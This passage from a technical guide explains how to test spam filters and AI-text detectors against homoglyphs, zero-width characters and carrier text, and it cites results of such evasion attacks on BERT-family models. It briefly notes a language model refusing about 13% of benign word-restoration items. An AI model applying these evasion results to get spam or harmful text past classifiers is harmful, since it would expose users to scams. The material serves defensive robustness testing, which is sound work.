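The last reader has by far the worst error rates but understood the point of the message. The third reader made only a small error by either measure but missed the most important word. The recognition rate for these four people is 25% if the rule requires an exact match and 75% if it requires only the word "refund". The tester should choose the rule before seeing any answers, to avoid picking the one that gives the preferred result.

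### Controls

People make mistakes even when copying ordinary text, so some of the messages should be left unaltered as a control. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) show the value of this control in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. They asked six university employees and students with native or near-native English to recover sentences in which software had replaced some characters with similar-looking ones. They used 60 to 120 sentences for each kind and amount of change.

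These readers copied only 72.5% of the unaltered sentences perfectly. Typical mistakes were misspellings and the wrong type of quotation mark. When the software had added accents to many of the letters, they copied 75% perfectly, although their character error rate was slightly higher. Without the unaltered sentences as a control, a tester might have concluded that accents made a quarter of sentences unreadable. The two sets also contained different numbers of quotation marks, which made the scores harder to compare. Using the same text in both conditions prevents this.

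Eger and colleagues also tried two harsher methods. One chose replacements with similar Unicode names, so a letter usually became another form of itself. The other compared pictures of the characters and sometimes chose a different letter, such as "b" for "h". Readers made more errors with the second method. Even when each character had an 80% chance of being replaced, readers recovered at least 93% of the characters on average.

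A reader who gets 93% of characters right may still misread many of the words in a short message. If the errors fell at random, that reader would get all six letters of "refund" right only about 65% of the time (0.93⁶). Real errors probably cluster in the hardest words, so more words would be fully correct, but a character score isn't enough to work out how many. Numbers were especially hard to recover. People can use the rest of a word to work out a damaged letter, but the rest of a sentence may not help them tell whether a refund was $320 or $370.

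A second control measures how often people guess the word from context. The tester replaces the altered word with a blank, as in "Claim your ______ today", and shows the sentence to a separate group. If 10 of 50 people type "refund", some of the correct answers for the altered word were probably guesses from context too.

Tests that ask people to find words hidden in carrier text also need a benign-only control, a set of messages with nothing hidden in them. The false alarm rate is the share of readers who report finding something in these messages.

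### How much 40 correct answers out of 50 can show

Suppose 50 people read an altered version of "Claim your refund today" and 40 of them type "refund". The recognition rate is 80%, but another 50 people would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of such tests.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions, especially those near 0% or 100%. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of readers and z as 1.96, the formula is:

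(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Putting in p = 0.8 and n = 50 gives (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, or 67% to 89%, so as many as a third of people might be unable to read the message. With 200 correct answers out of 250, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to about 75% to 84%.

To show that at least 80% of such readers can recognise the word, at least 46 out of 50 must get it right, because the whole interval lies above 80% only then, and 40 out of 50 isn't enough. Even a perfect score can fall short in a small test, since 10 out of 10 gives an interval of 72% to 100%.

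Suppose another 50 people see the unaltered message and 49 of them type "refund". The alteration appears to reduce the share who type it by 18 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives a range of about 6 to 31 points for the reduction. The alteration almost certainly harms legibility, but the test doesn't show whether the harm is slight or serious.

These calculations assume one answer per person. If 50 people each read 20 messages, the tester has 1,000 answers, but answers from the same person tend to be similar because some people read better than others. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person means the 1,000 answers give only about as much information as 345 independent ones. The tester can account for this by calculating a score for each person and basing the interval on those 50 scores.

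### Other questions to ask readers

Typing takes effort, so researchers often use quicker methods. The simplest is to ask people whether they can read the text, but a reader who confidently misreads "refund" as "defund" will answer yes.

In a paired comparison, people choose which of two versions is easier to read. This avoids differences in how generously people use a rating scale. But the choice doesn't show that anybody can read the preferred version, and people may prefer one of two versions that are equally readable. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a study of altered Chinese characters, measured readability and preference separately. Two annotators tried to identify the originals of 572 altered forms without any context, and at least one of them identified every form correctly. Yet when annotators compared 200 pairs and expressed a preference, they usually favoured one type of alteration over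 the other.

Some studies show readers the original as well. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) put original and altered reviews side by side and asked people to rate them from "very close" to "very different". That is a sensible way to measure similarity, but it can't measure legibility because readers can see the original wording. The raters also often disagreed. When three people rated the same pair, they all chose the same point on the five-point scale for only 14% of film reviews and 7% of customer reviews.

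Timed reading can reveal a difference in speed between two versions that everyone identifies correctly, such as "refnud" and "erfund". The clock should stop when the reader presses a key to hide the message, before they start typing, so that the result doesn't include typing time. Times also vary widely between people, so the tester should compare each person's times for altered text with their own times for normal text.

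Typed answers are the best main measure of legibility, and reading time is a useful addition. Paired comparisons are better for narrowing a long list of candidates before the test.

### Bold, highlighting and layout in a two-round study

Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, used paired comparisons in this way before asking people to type. They wanted to know which layouts and styles let readers pick out abusive phrases spread through harmless carrier text. Three fragment sizes (whole words, pieces of words, and a mixture of pieces and single letters), six placements and six styles made 108 combinations.

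In the first round, 120 people recruited online compared pairs of passages on phones or computers. The researchers kept the 21 combinations that phone users chose more than 80% of the time, counting "equally easy" as a choice for both. Highlighting and bold usually did best. Masking letters with underscores did worst, and people often chose it less than 20% of the time. Style made more difference than placement or fragment size. Computer users chose slightly more of the combinations, perhaps because of their larger screens, but ranked them in much the same order.

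The second round tested those 21 combinations on 250 people, all using phones. The carrier texts resembled reviews of hotels, films, restaurants, music and products, with 50 readers for each topic. Readers said whether they recognised the phrase fully, partly or not at all, and then typed the words they had found. The researchers checked the typed answers with software and by hand.

| Full recognition | Lowest combination | Highest combination | Average |
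|---|---|---|---|
| According to readers | 74% | 94% | 83% |
| After checking | 72% | 92% | 80% |

The averages are close partly because mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. Some people said they had recognised only part of a phrase but typed all of it. Others said they had recognised all of it but typed only one or two striking words, or words from the carrier text. Self-reports gave a fair average here, but they would be a poor guide to whether a particular person had read a particular message.

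Highlighted whole words in random positions had the highest checked rate, about 92%, and bold whole words in random positions reached about 85%. The check accepted answers that conveyed the meaning with minor errors, so an exact-match rule would have given lower figures.

Yang and colleagues also ran two surveys that contained only benign texts. In one, 122 people reported abusive content in 2.74% of the texts. In the other, which used the paired layout, 125 people reported it in 3.40%. Readers were therefore not answering yes to every text.

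The researchers warned readers about harmful language and asked them to look for it, so the readers probably searched more carefully than someone scrolling through reviews would. The low false alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because a warning can help people find more of the harmful phrases without causing more false alarms. The researchers accept that their rates apply to informed, attentive readers. A tester who wants to know what people notice unprompted could ask them to summarise the review and see whether they mention the phrase.

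The first round is also weak evidence about reading. People only had to say which version made the content easier to recognise, so a combination could score well just because it was shown beside less legible ones. Combinations averaged about 44 appearances each across phones and computers, and fewer on phones alone. With 44 appearances, a score of 80% has a confidence interval of roughly 66% to 89%, so chance must have affected which combinations fell just above or below the cut-off.

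The 80% average covers only 21 combinations that had already done well with earlier readers. It leaves out the other 87, including most or all of those with masked letters. The average is a fair estimate for the selected combinations under these conditions, but it would almost certainly be too high for a typographic change picked at random.

Comparing many combinations can also produce false positives. Twenty-one combinations form 210 pairs, and at the usual 5% level about ten pairs would appear to differ even if all the combinations were equally readable. Yang and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which lowers the significance threshold to 5% divided by 210 for the strongest result and relaxes it slightly for each result after that. A tester who compares many kinds of change needs a similar correction.

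### How LEGIT collected its judgements

Reader studies are slow, so Seth, Stureborg and colleagues collected about 30,000 legibility judgements to train software to predict them. They describe the dataset, LEGIT (short for "legibility tests"), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023).

The researchers started with 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. Software ranked thousands of Unicode characters by how much they looked like each letter, then replaced some of the letters in each word. One setting controlled the share of letters replaced, and another controlled how far down the ranking the software went for replacements. At first it replaced about half the letters, typically with characters ranked around 25th. In two later rounds, the researchers made the settings for the two versions of a word more similar to make choosing between them harder.

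Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw two altered versions of the same word but not the original. They clicked the more legible one or chose "equally legible" or "both illegible". Everyone saw the words as pictures in the same font.

The researchers kept 150 workers and excluded 686 who failed their first check, many of whom seemed to be clicking at random. To pass, workers had to agree with the researchers' answers on at least 70% of the sample pairs. This check removes careless workers, but it can also remove honest ones who see the words differently. Asking people to type an unaltered word would catch the careless workers without excluding the honest ones.

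Response time is another common check, but the cutoff must suit the task. Yang and colleagues rejected people who consistently answered in two or three seconds, which is too fast to read a paragraph. LEGIT's workers typically spent about two seconds on each pair, which is plausible for single words.

Three workers judged each pair in the data reserved for testing the software. All three agreed on 49.1% of pairs, and two agreed on another 43.6%. The researchers removed the remaining 7.3%, which made the test somewhat easier.

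They then turned the choices into labels. If a worker chose "equally legible", both versions counted as legible, and if the worker chose "both illegible", both counted as illegible. If the worker preferred one version, that version counted as legible and the other received no label, because the worker might or might not have been able to read it.

LEGIT's labels are self-reports because workers didn't type the word they read. If an altered "man" looked like "ban", a worker would call it perfectly legible. To reduce such errors, Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words, since longer words are less likely to look like other words when altered. A tester who collects typed answers can keep short words and measure how often these misreadings happen.

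### How well software predicts legibility

The researchers trained TrOCR, an OCR model, on pictures of each altered word next to the original. They also trained ByT5, a language model that processes text as bytes, so unfamiliar characters don't disrupt its tokens.

TrOCR gives each altered word a score, s, and treats anything above 0 as legible. For a pair of versions with scores s₁ and s₂, training uses 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) as the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer the first. If the scores are 2 and 0.5, the estimate is 82%. The best version of the model was trained on both the legibility labels and the preferences.

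The first column of results gives each method's F1 score (described earlier) for finding legible words. The second shows how often each method picked the version that people found more legible.

| Method | F1 score for legibility | Accuracy in choosing the more legible version |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 0.677 | 50.0% |
| Using only the two damage settings | 0.665 | 74.4% |
| Comparing pictures of the letters, without a trained model | 0.845 | 79.0% |
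| ByT5 (base version) | 0.889 | 76.9% |
| TrOCR, trained on both tasks | 0.905 | 85.8% |

These produced LEGIT's headline figures of 0.91 and 0.86. ByT5 did nearly as well as TrOCR at separating legible words from illegible ones, although it received no images. It did much worse than TrOCR at judging which of two words was easier to read.

The F1 score makes the predictor look better than it is. The accuracy, precision and recall that Seth and colleagues report for TrOCR imply that about 70% of the test words were legible. They also imply that TrOCR wrongly accepted about one in five illegible words. With that share of legible words, calling every word legible would give an F1 score of about 0.82, well above the 0.677 in the table. The error rate on illegible words matters more than the F1 score to someone who wants to know that people can read a message.

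The model was also less accurate on doubtful cases, which are often the ones a tester will want help with. Its F1 score was 0.960 for words on which all three workers gave the same answer, 0.850 where only two did, and 0.726 for words with more than 40% of their letters replaced.

LEGIT covers only letter substitutions in single words, so its predictor wasn't trained on missing spaces, swapped letters or words scattered through carrier text. Seth and colleagues regard its estimates as a lower bound on legibility, because the surrounding sentence usually helps people work out a word. The predictor also needs the original word as input, so it can estimate how readable an alteration is but can't decipher an unknown altered word.

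### When software can replace readers

A tester doesn't need readers or a trained predictor when the original and altered messages produce exactly the same pixels on a device, because nobody can see a difference on that device. Software can check this for thousands of homoglyphs and invisible characters, as long as it repeats the check for each relevant font and screen width.

For visible substitutions, a predictor such as LEGIT's can rank a long list of candidates and reject the least legible. The tester should still show the best ones to people. Otherwise, the final list will include words that the software wrongly accepted, and the tester won't be able to tell which they are.

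Transcribing an image with OCR is a poor substitute for testing with a human reader, because the result depends heavily on the software. Lee and colleagues gave 15 systems images of documents that contained scrambled words such as "prbolem". Traditional OCR programs never changed these words back to the original. Among vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, Gemini-3-Flash also never did, but Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled words and olmOCR-2-7B restored 59%. A tester who counted restored words as legible would therefore get anything from 0% to 59% for the same documents, depending on the system.

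Vision-language models can also fail on text that people read easily. İncidelen and colleagues tested six models, and none read more than 1% of the shaded texts in the larger images, even when the instructions explained how to find the texts. The same models read at least 93.7% of the texts in the small images.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, found a similar gap with eight-letter English words whose two halves overlapped in different colours. Ten native speakers read all the words, while the best model read about 20%. "Keyboard" was much easier than "hardware" for models, but there was no meaningful difference for people, so the models' scores couldn't be used to rank the words by difficulty for people.

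Before replacing readers with a model for a larger project, a tester can check whether the model's judgements agree with the readers'. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares a model with each human annotator, and the model passes if it does well enough against at least half of them. The test requires the same people to judge every item, which is awkward for a legibility study in which readers see different versions.

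*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test needs at least three human judgements for each item. It measures how well three people's judgements agree, replaces one of the three with the software's judgement, and measures the agreement again. It repeats this many times with random samples of items and judgements. The software passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that agreement doesn't fall by more than a small margin.

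The margin depends on how much people already disagree. Suppose agreement among readers is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. By default, disagreement may grow by a tenth, from 0.4 to 0.44, so agreement may fall to 0.56.

About 100 items are often enough for this test, which makes it affordable. When Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in only 35% of cases with standard instructions and 47% with the best instructions for each model. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so a model's success at judging something else is weak evidence that it will judge legibility well.

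The human judgements should come from typed answers that the tester has marked right or wrong. If they came from self-reports, the software could pass by repeating people's mistakes about what they can read. The sample also needs some messages that most people can't read. When nearly every message is easy, even a program that always answers "legible" will usually match the readers. A pass applies only to the kinds of change, fonts and readers in the sample. For example, a program that passed on digits substituted for letters would need a new test before it judged missing spaces.

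## Measuring how far a classifier's decisions change

After finding out which altered messages people can read, a tester measures how many of them the classifier gets wrong. The result depends on what the tester includes in the count. In the worked example below, 27%, 33% and 40% are all correct miss rates for the same run of a spam filter.

### The procedure

1. Collect spam and legitimate messages that the filter did not learn from, and fix its decision threshold.
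2. Run the filter on the unaltered messages and record its clean accuracy, the share it labels correctly, separately for spam and legitimate mail.
3. Make altered copies of the same messages at several strengths, for example with 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the letters replaced.
4. Run the filter on the copies with the same normalisation and threshold.
5. Take only the spam messages that the filter caught when clean, and count how many it now misses.
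6. Show the altered copies to readers, and repeat the count for the messages they can read.
7. Count the legitimate messages that the filter labels as spam, before and after alteration.

Because every message has its own altered copy, differences in topic or length can't explain a change in the result. Comparing different groups of texts is riskier. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, tested seven detectors of machine-written text against 11 kinds of edit, and for some results they grouped the edited texts by the share of tokens changed. One detector caught 80.0% of the unaltered machine-written texts but 82.8% of the machine-written texts with 5% to 10% of their tokens changed. The edits probably didn't help the detector, since that group contained a different mix of texts and of edits, and some edits are easier to handle than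 others.

The tester should also check that the copies differ from the originals. In the same study, 28.5% of the "misspelled" texts had no measurable change. If three in ten copies are identical to the originals, a 10% miss rate among the altered copies will appear as 7% across all copies.

A language model that writes its answer in words can also fail by producing an answer that isn't on the list of labels. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* counted such answers separately from wrong labels when it analysed errors on one set of requests. The distinction matters for a spam filter because the surrounding software may either deliver the message or hold it back when the answer is unusable.

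### A worked example

Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 unaltered spam messages. The tester then alters all of them in the same way, and the filter misses 360 of the 900 it had caught, or 40%. People can read 720 of the altered messages.

| Altered message | Filter misses it | Filter catches it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can read it | 240 | 480 | 720 |
| People can't read it | 120 | 60 | 180 |
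| Total | 360 | 540 | 900 |

The filter misses 240 (33%) of the 720 messages that people can read. This rate matters most because spam that nobody can read doesn't help its sender. The filter misses two-thirds of the illegible messages, so including them makes it look worse than it is.

The same 240 messages are 27% of all 900. This lower rate is useful for comparing kinds of change because it accounts for how many messages each change makes illegible. Suppose a harsher change leaves only 90 messages legible and the filter misses 60 of them. The filter's miss rate among legible messages is then 67%, but only 7% of the 900 messages are both legible and missed.

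The Wilson interval for 240 out of 720 runs from about 30% to 37%. It allows for the limited number of messages but not for mistakes in judging which ones are legible. If having several people read each of the 900 messages costs too much, the tester can show readers a random sample and calculate the rates from that, with a wider interval.

The calculation leaves out the 100 spam messages that the filter missed from the start, since an alteration can't cause a mistake that was already there. An alteration can correct a mistake, though, because a digit in the middle of a word can make spam easier to recognise, as "V1agra" did for Paul Graham's filter. If the filter now catches 15 of those 100 messages, it catches 555 of the 1,000, and its overall catch rate falls from 90% to 55.5%. A report should give the 15 separately because they offset part of the loss in the overall rate.

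A tester comparing two filters should run both on the same altered messages and use McNemar's test, which uses only the messages on which the filters disagree. If the first filter misses 50 messages that the second catches, and the second misses 30 that the first catches, the test statistic is (50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30), or 5.0. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. Detecting a small gap requires many messages. The study of 41 models applied this test to its five best models on 500 requests to a voice assistant, and none of the ten pairs differed significantly.

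### False positives at the same threshold

A miss rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a filter that labelled every message as spam would never miss an altered one. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 legitimate messages when they are unaltered and 150 when they are altered in the same way as the spam. Its false positive rate is then 2% in ordinary use and 15% for people whose messages contain such changes by accident. The higher rate matters a great deal for typing errors and much less for look-alike letters, which few people type by mistake.

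In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) show how much the choice of threshold can change a result. They tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 98.5% of machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3% of research abstracts written by people. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts.

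The reported success rate of look-alike letters against this detector rose from 30% at the lower threshold to 97% at the higher one. Almost none of that increase can be due to the letters, because at the higher threshold the detector missed nearly 99% of unaltered machine-written texts. Counting only texts that the detector classified correctly before alteration would have avoided this problem.

Li and colleagues used a separate set of texts to set each detector's threshold at the score that flagged about 5% of human writing, then kept that threshold for the test. On the test texts, the seven detectors flagged between 4.6% and 6.0% of human writing, so their catch rates could be compared. A tester who lowers a filter's threshold to catch more altered spam should recalculate both the miss rate and the false positive rate.

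### What character changes did to one model

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, late November 2026) reports a large set of tests on Laya, an open model that makes decisions about text. Laya receives a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. Each of the 566 test items had 3 to 12 options. In one, Laya had to judge the sentiment of "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." A language model wrote all the texts and their labels, and a second language model agreed with at least 94% of the labels in the files the items came from.

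Khan and P's fine-tuned version of Laya chose the right option for 87.1% of the unaltered items, or about 493. The table shows the share of those items it no longer answered correctly after each change.

| Change to the text | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
| Variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
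| Soft hyphens at 30% | 41% |
| Zero-width spaces after 30% of characters | 36.5% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes for 30% of letters | 19.7% |
| Combining accents | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes at 30% | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes at 10% | 5.7% |
| Right-to-left override | 2.6% |

A loss of 72% is close to what random guessing would produce. With this mixture of 3, 5 and 12 options, a random guesser would get about 22% of the 493 items right and so lose about 78%. The zero-width spaces therefore left the model with very little usable information. A spam filter in the same position could lose far more or far less than 72%, depending on its default label. If it defaults to "legitimate" whenever it can't interpret a message, it will miss all the altered spam.

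The model lost only about 28 of the 493 answers when 10% of the letters were replaced with Cyrillic ones, a tenth of the loss from replacing every letter that has a look-alike. Testing a single strength isn't enough, because a reader could fairly conclude from one row of the table that Cyrillic letters fool the model and from another that the model tolerates them.

Khan and P found that the loss was greater for changes that increased the number of tokens more. They ranked 16 changes by each measure, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean the same order. This fits the explanation that these changes work by breaking words into unfamiliar pieces. However, the changes that add the most tokens also tend to alter the most characters, so the ranking can't show which matters more.

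More tokens can also push part of the message out of the model's input. Laya accepts 512 tokens, including the question and the options, and Khan and P don't report how many altered texts exceeded that limit. Li and colleagues' detectors had the same limit, and 5.2% of clean texts, 87.3% of texts with look-alike letters and 99.4% of texts with zero-width spaces exceeded it. Their texts may well be longer than Laya's, so these percentages can't be applied to Laya, but even a short message can exceed the limit. In the BPE example, a letter followed by a zero-width space takes four tokens, so 512 tokens hold 128 letters, fewer than the 160 characters of an ordinary text message.

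To separate the two effects, the tester can count the tokens in every altered copy and repeat the calculation with only the copies that fit within the model's input limit. The tester can also cut the clean message where the altered one was cut off. If the filter also misses the shortened clean message, losing the end of the text was enough to cause the mistake.

Fine-tuning made Laya more accurate on unaltered text but only slightly more tolerant of Unicode changes. Before fine-tuning, Laya got 74.7% of the items right and lost an average of 36.2% of its correct answers across 12 Unicode changes. The fine-tuned version lost 34.9%.

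Khan and P state that readers can't see any of the character changes, but they didn't test this, and full-width letters and accents are visible. Most people could probably still read full-width letters, and comparing screenshots would show whether the zero-width spaces were invisible. Until someone runs those checks, the table gives losses among all right answers, whether or not people could read the changed texts.

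### A steeper curve for look-alike letters

Creanga and Dinu replaced letters in machine-written texts with look-alikes at five strengths, then ran the detector that had flagged so many research abstracts. It had correctly classified all of these texts as machine-written before the letters were replaced.

| Strength | Average letters replaced per text | Texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
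| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

The miss rate stops rising at a strength of about 20%, although the number of replaced letters keeps growing, so the software had not run out of letters to replace. At 30%, the detector still caught 59% of the texts, and the average score was 0.584. The two figures are also close at every other strength, as they would be if nearly every text scored close to 0 or close to 1. The replacements seem to flip some texts completely and barely affect the rest. Finding out what distinguishes the two groups would be more useful than testing a sixth strength.

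At 10%, this detector missed 32% of texts, while Laya lost 5.7% of its answers. The difference may come from the task. A few intact words are often enough to show what a message is about, but this detector seems to draw on evidence from the whole text. Creanga and Dinu found no single-word replacement worth making in 49 of 50 texts. Look-alikes scattered through a text would disturb evidence throughout it. The two studies also used different models and texts, so the task may not be the only reason.

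Creanga and Dinu attribute the drop to look-alikes turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones. RoBERTa doesn't produce unknown tokens in this case, because its tokeniser works on bytes and has a token for each of the 256 possible values, so it can represent any text. The Cyrillic "е" still reaches the model as the two bytes in the BPE example.

The first half of the explanation is still correct. The bytes of a Cyrillic letter are rare inside English words. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) gives a similar account of changes in capitalisation. Its detector uses GPT-Neo, a 2021 model whose tokeniser also works on bytes. Changing the case of text still changes the tokens and the probabilities the model calculates from them.

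An "unknown" marker, like the one in the 2018 hate speech classifiers, hides a word's spelling from the model. RoBERTa receives the identity of every letter but hasn't learned to use it, so further training could in principle help. A tester can tell which situation applies by running the tokeniser on an altered word and looking for the marker.

### A spam filter that barely changed

Some tests find almost no effect. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to detect spam text messages. It labelled 98.75% of the clean test messages correctly, catching 66 of 71 spam messages and wrongly flagging 2 legitimate ones.

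They then altered a few spam messages in stages. First they replaced some letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer" and "URG3NT", then they added stray spaces, and finally they appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time." The estimated probability of spam mostly stayed high, and the filter did not reclassify any of the displayed messages from spam to legitimate. The filter had missed one message in its original form, and the digits raised that message's score from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

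The result is believable for mild changes. A message that begins "WINNER!! As a valued network customer" and mentions a claim code has plenty of other signs of spam. But a few messages can't show that misses are rare. If ten out of ten messages are still classified as spam, the Wilson interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 28%. Testing the same changes on all 66 messages the filter caught would have taken little extra work, and if the filter had missed none, the upper limit would have fallen to 5.5%.

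Hummel and colleagues also added the three kinds of change in a fixed order, each on top of the ones before, so they can't say what the spaces or the harmless phrase would have done alone. They didn't replace whole words with look-alikes or put a zero-width space after every character, the sort of change that made Laya lose most of its answers. Their finding that mild edits did little is consistent with *Antares-Smaug*, which reported large losses but also found that mild edits did little.

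### Separating typography from other causes

**Dilution by carrier text.** Ordinary text around a spam message can lower its score even if every letter is normal, because the filter receives more evidence that the message is legitimate. To separate this dilution from the effect of typography, the tester needs four versions of each message. Suppose the results for the 900 messages caught when clean are as follows:

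| Version | Messages missed |
|---|---|
| Message alone, ordinary letters | 0 (0%) |
| Message alone, altered letters | 90 (10%) |
| Message in carrier text, ordinary letters | 405 (45%) |
| Message in carrier text, altered letters | 495 (55%) |

The four versions show that carrier text alone accounts for 45 points of the 55% miss rate and that altered letters add 10, with or without the carrier text. A tester who ran only the first and last versions would wrongly attribute all 55 points to the letters. In other tests the two effects might not simply add up, and running all four versions would show that too.

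Readers need to see all four versions as well. If they can't find "Claim your refund today" in the carrier text when nothing marks its words, both they and the filter have missed the message, so that version doesn't show that people can read something the filter can't.

Measured results suggest that dilution can have a large effect. Adding 100 words of neutral text after each item made Laya lose 17% of its right answers, three times the loss from replacing 10% of the letters with Cyrillic ones. The added text fit within the model's limit, so nothing was cut off. Adding 300 words had about the same effect, a loss of 16%. Yang and colleagues also found large drops in detection by moderation systems, but carrier text could produce much of that drop without any special formatting.

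If the message in the carrier text is bold and the system extracts plain text, extraction removes the only feature that showed which words belonged together. Any misses then come from both that loss and the carrier text.

The tester can separate these causes by saving the exact text that reaches the model, then rerunning the test with the markup left in. A model that accepts images can also receive a screenshot. If the model then catches the message, the earlier failure came from how the system prepared the text. If it still misses the message, it received the formatting but didn't use it. A spam filter trained only on plain text may treat the markup as noise, so this second result is more informative for a general language model.

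A filter that misses "rеfund" with a Cyrillic "е" may also miss the typo "refubd". In that case its weakness is unfamiliar spelling in general, and a report that blamed only look-alike letters would describe the problem too narrowly. The control is a set of copies with typing errors in the same words and the same number of changed letters.

The strength of different kinds of changes must be matched before their effects are compared. In the texts that Li and colleagues used, a typical misspelled text had 1.2% of its tokens changed, compared with 96.3% for a text with look-alikes. If a benchmark uses such unequal changes and finds a small loss for misspellings and a large loss for look-alikes, the difference mostly reflects how much of the text was changed.

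The tester can match either the number of changed letters or the number of changed tokens, but usually not both. Matching letters is better for finding which change does more harm for the same visible disturbance, while matching tokens is better for testing whether anything besides the disrupted tokens affects the classifier's decisions.

### Alterations that people really write

Software that alters letters at random doesn't choose them as a person would. "Claim your refund today" has 20 letters, so a strength of 10% means changing two. Random selection has a 48% chance of leaving "refund" untouched, whereas someone trying to hide the message's purpose would probably start with that word.

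In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch asked people which words in a post they would disguise. They argue that altering every word in a test probably overstates how vulnerable the systems are, while altering one word at random probably understates it. The systems were almost as vulnerable to realistic changes, made to the words people chose, as to an attack that used a model's internal workings to select words, though this may depend on people knowing which words are likely to cause trouble.

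For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) collected disguised spellings of abusive words that people had written online, and had people check the results. They found that these spellings differed from those in earlier collections made by software. However, software placed the spellings in the test sentences, one to a sentence, so the collection is good evidence of how people spell a disguised word, but not of how many words they disguise or which ones.

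*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects complete sentences from scam emails as their senders wrote them. The sentences come from 262,258 reports submitted to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. Removing non-English text and splitting the emails left 325,580 sentences, of which 26,591 (8%) contained visually altered characters. The senders mostly altered vowels. They also used some invisible control characters that earlier studies had not covered, so a test made only of well-known look-alikes would have missed these.

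The researchers then used software to alter the other sentences with the random replacement method that Eger and colleagues had tested on readers, and compared how easily programs could restore the original words. A spelling checker restored 89% of the words in the real altered sentences and 71% in the artificial ones. A model that works on single characters, trained on 1% of the sentences of each kind, restored 97% in the real sentences and 53% in the artificial ones. It did much worse on the artificial sentences even though it had about eleven times as many of them to learn from, which suggests that real senders reuse the same few substitutions.

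Part of that advantage may come from repeated sentences. Scammers send the same email to many people, and the researchers divided the sentences at random, so near-copies of one email could have ended up in both the training and the test data. A tester building a similar collection should keep all copies of a message in the same set. The study also tested restoring words rather than classifying messages, so it doesn't show how many of these emails a spam filter would miss.

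GPT-4o mini, one of the models compared, refused to help with about 13% of the sentences. In the accuracy figures, a refusal counts as a failure to restore the words, although the model may have refused because it read them correctly. Testers should count refusals separately.

Reported emails are also biased, because nobody reports a message that a filter has already stopped. They are a sensible choice for estimating how well a filter handles the alterations that reach people now, but they go out of date as senders change their habits. Artificial copies are better for measuring how the miss rate rises as the alterations get stronger, because the tester controls exactly how much of each message changes.

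### The age of the models

A paper's date doesn't reliably indicate the age of the models in it. RoBERTa and DistilBERT date from 2019, and most of the machine-written text in the data behind Creanga and Dinu's test came from Bloomz, a 2022 model. The comparison of 41 models appeared in July 2026 but included GPT-J from 2021 and BLOOM from 2022. GPT-4o mini came out in 2024. Laya is newer, but the ModernBERT network inside it dates from December 2024.

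These results don't describe the leading commercial systems of late 2026, though cheap filters may keep using small models like these for years.

The report should give each model's exact version, the date of the test, and the threshold. A company can update an online service without renaming it, so the tester should run the clean and altered messages on the same day. Otherwise, an update could look like an effect of the alteration.

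## Cleaning text before it is classified

Repairing text with software before classifying it prevents some of a classifier's misses. In Creanga and Dinu's test of look-alike letters, NFKC normalisation, which restores full-width letters, left the detector's miss rate at 41%. A lookup table that replaced each look-alike with the Latin letter it resembles cut the rate to 2%.

A cleaning pipeline is a series of such rules. Each rule repairs some changes, misses others and damages some ordinary text. A sensible order for English messages is:

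1. Put the characters in the order in which the reader sees them.
2. Delete invisible characters.
3. Apply NFKC.
4. Replace look-alikes with ordinary letters.
5. Convert capitals to lowercase.
6. Repair the spacing.
7. Correct the spelling.

Steps that involve guessing, such as spelling correction, come last because a guess is more likely to be right once the word's other errors are fixed. For example, a spelling checker is unlikely to correct "rеfnud" to "refund" while its "е" is still Cyrillic.

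### What NFKC repairs and damages

NFKC replaces characters that Unicode records as variants with the characters they are variants of. It changes a full-width "ｅ" to "e" but leaves a Cyrillic "е" unchanged, because Unicode does not record the Cyrillic letter as a variant of "e".

| Text | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| ｒｅｆｕｎｄ, in full-width letters | refund |
| rеfund, with a Cyrillic "е" | No change |
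| refund, with a zero-width space inside | No change |
| r3fund, r e f u n d or refnud | No change |
| a refund of $320² | a refund of $3202 |
| within 1¼ hours | within 11⁄4 hours |

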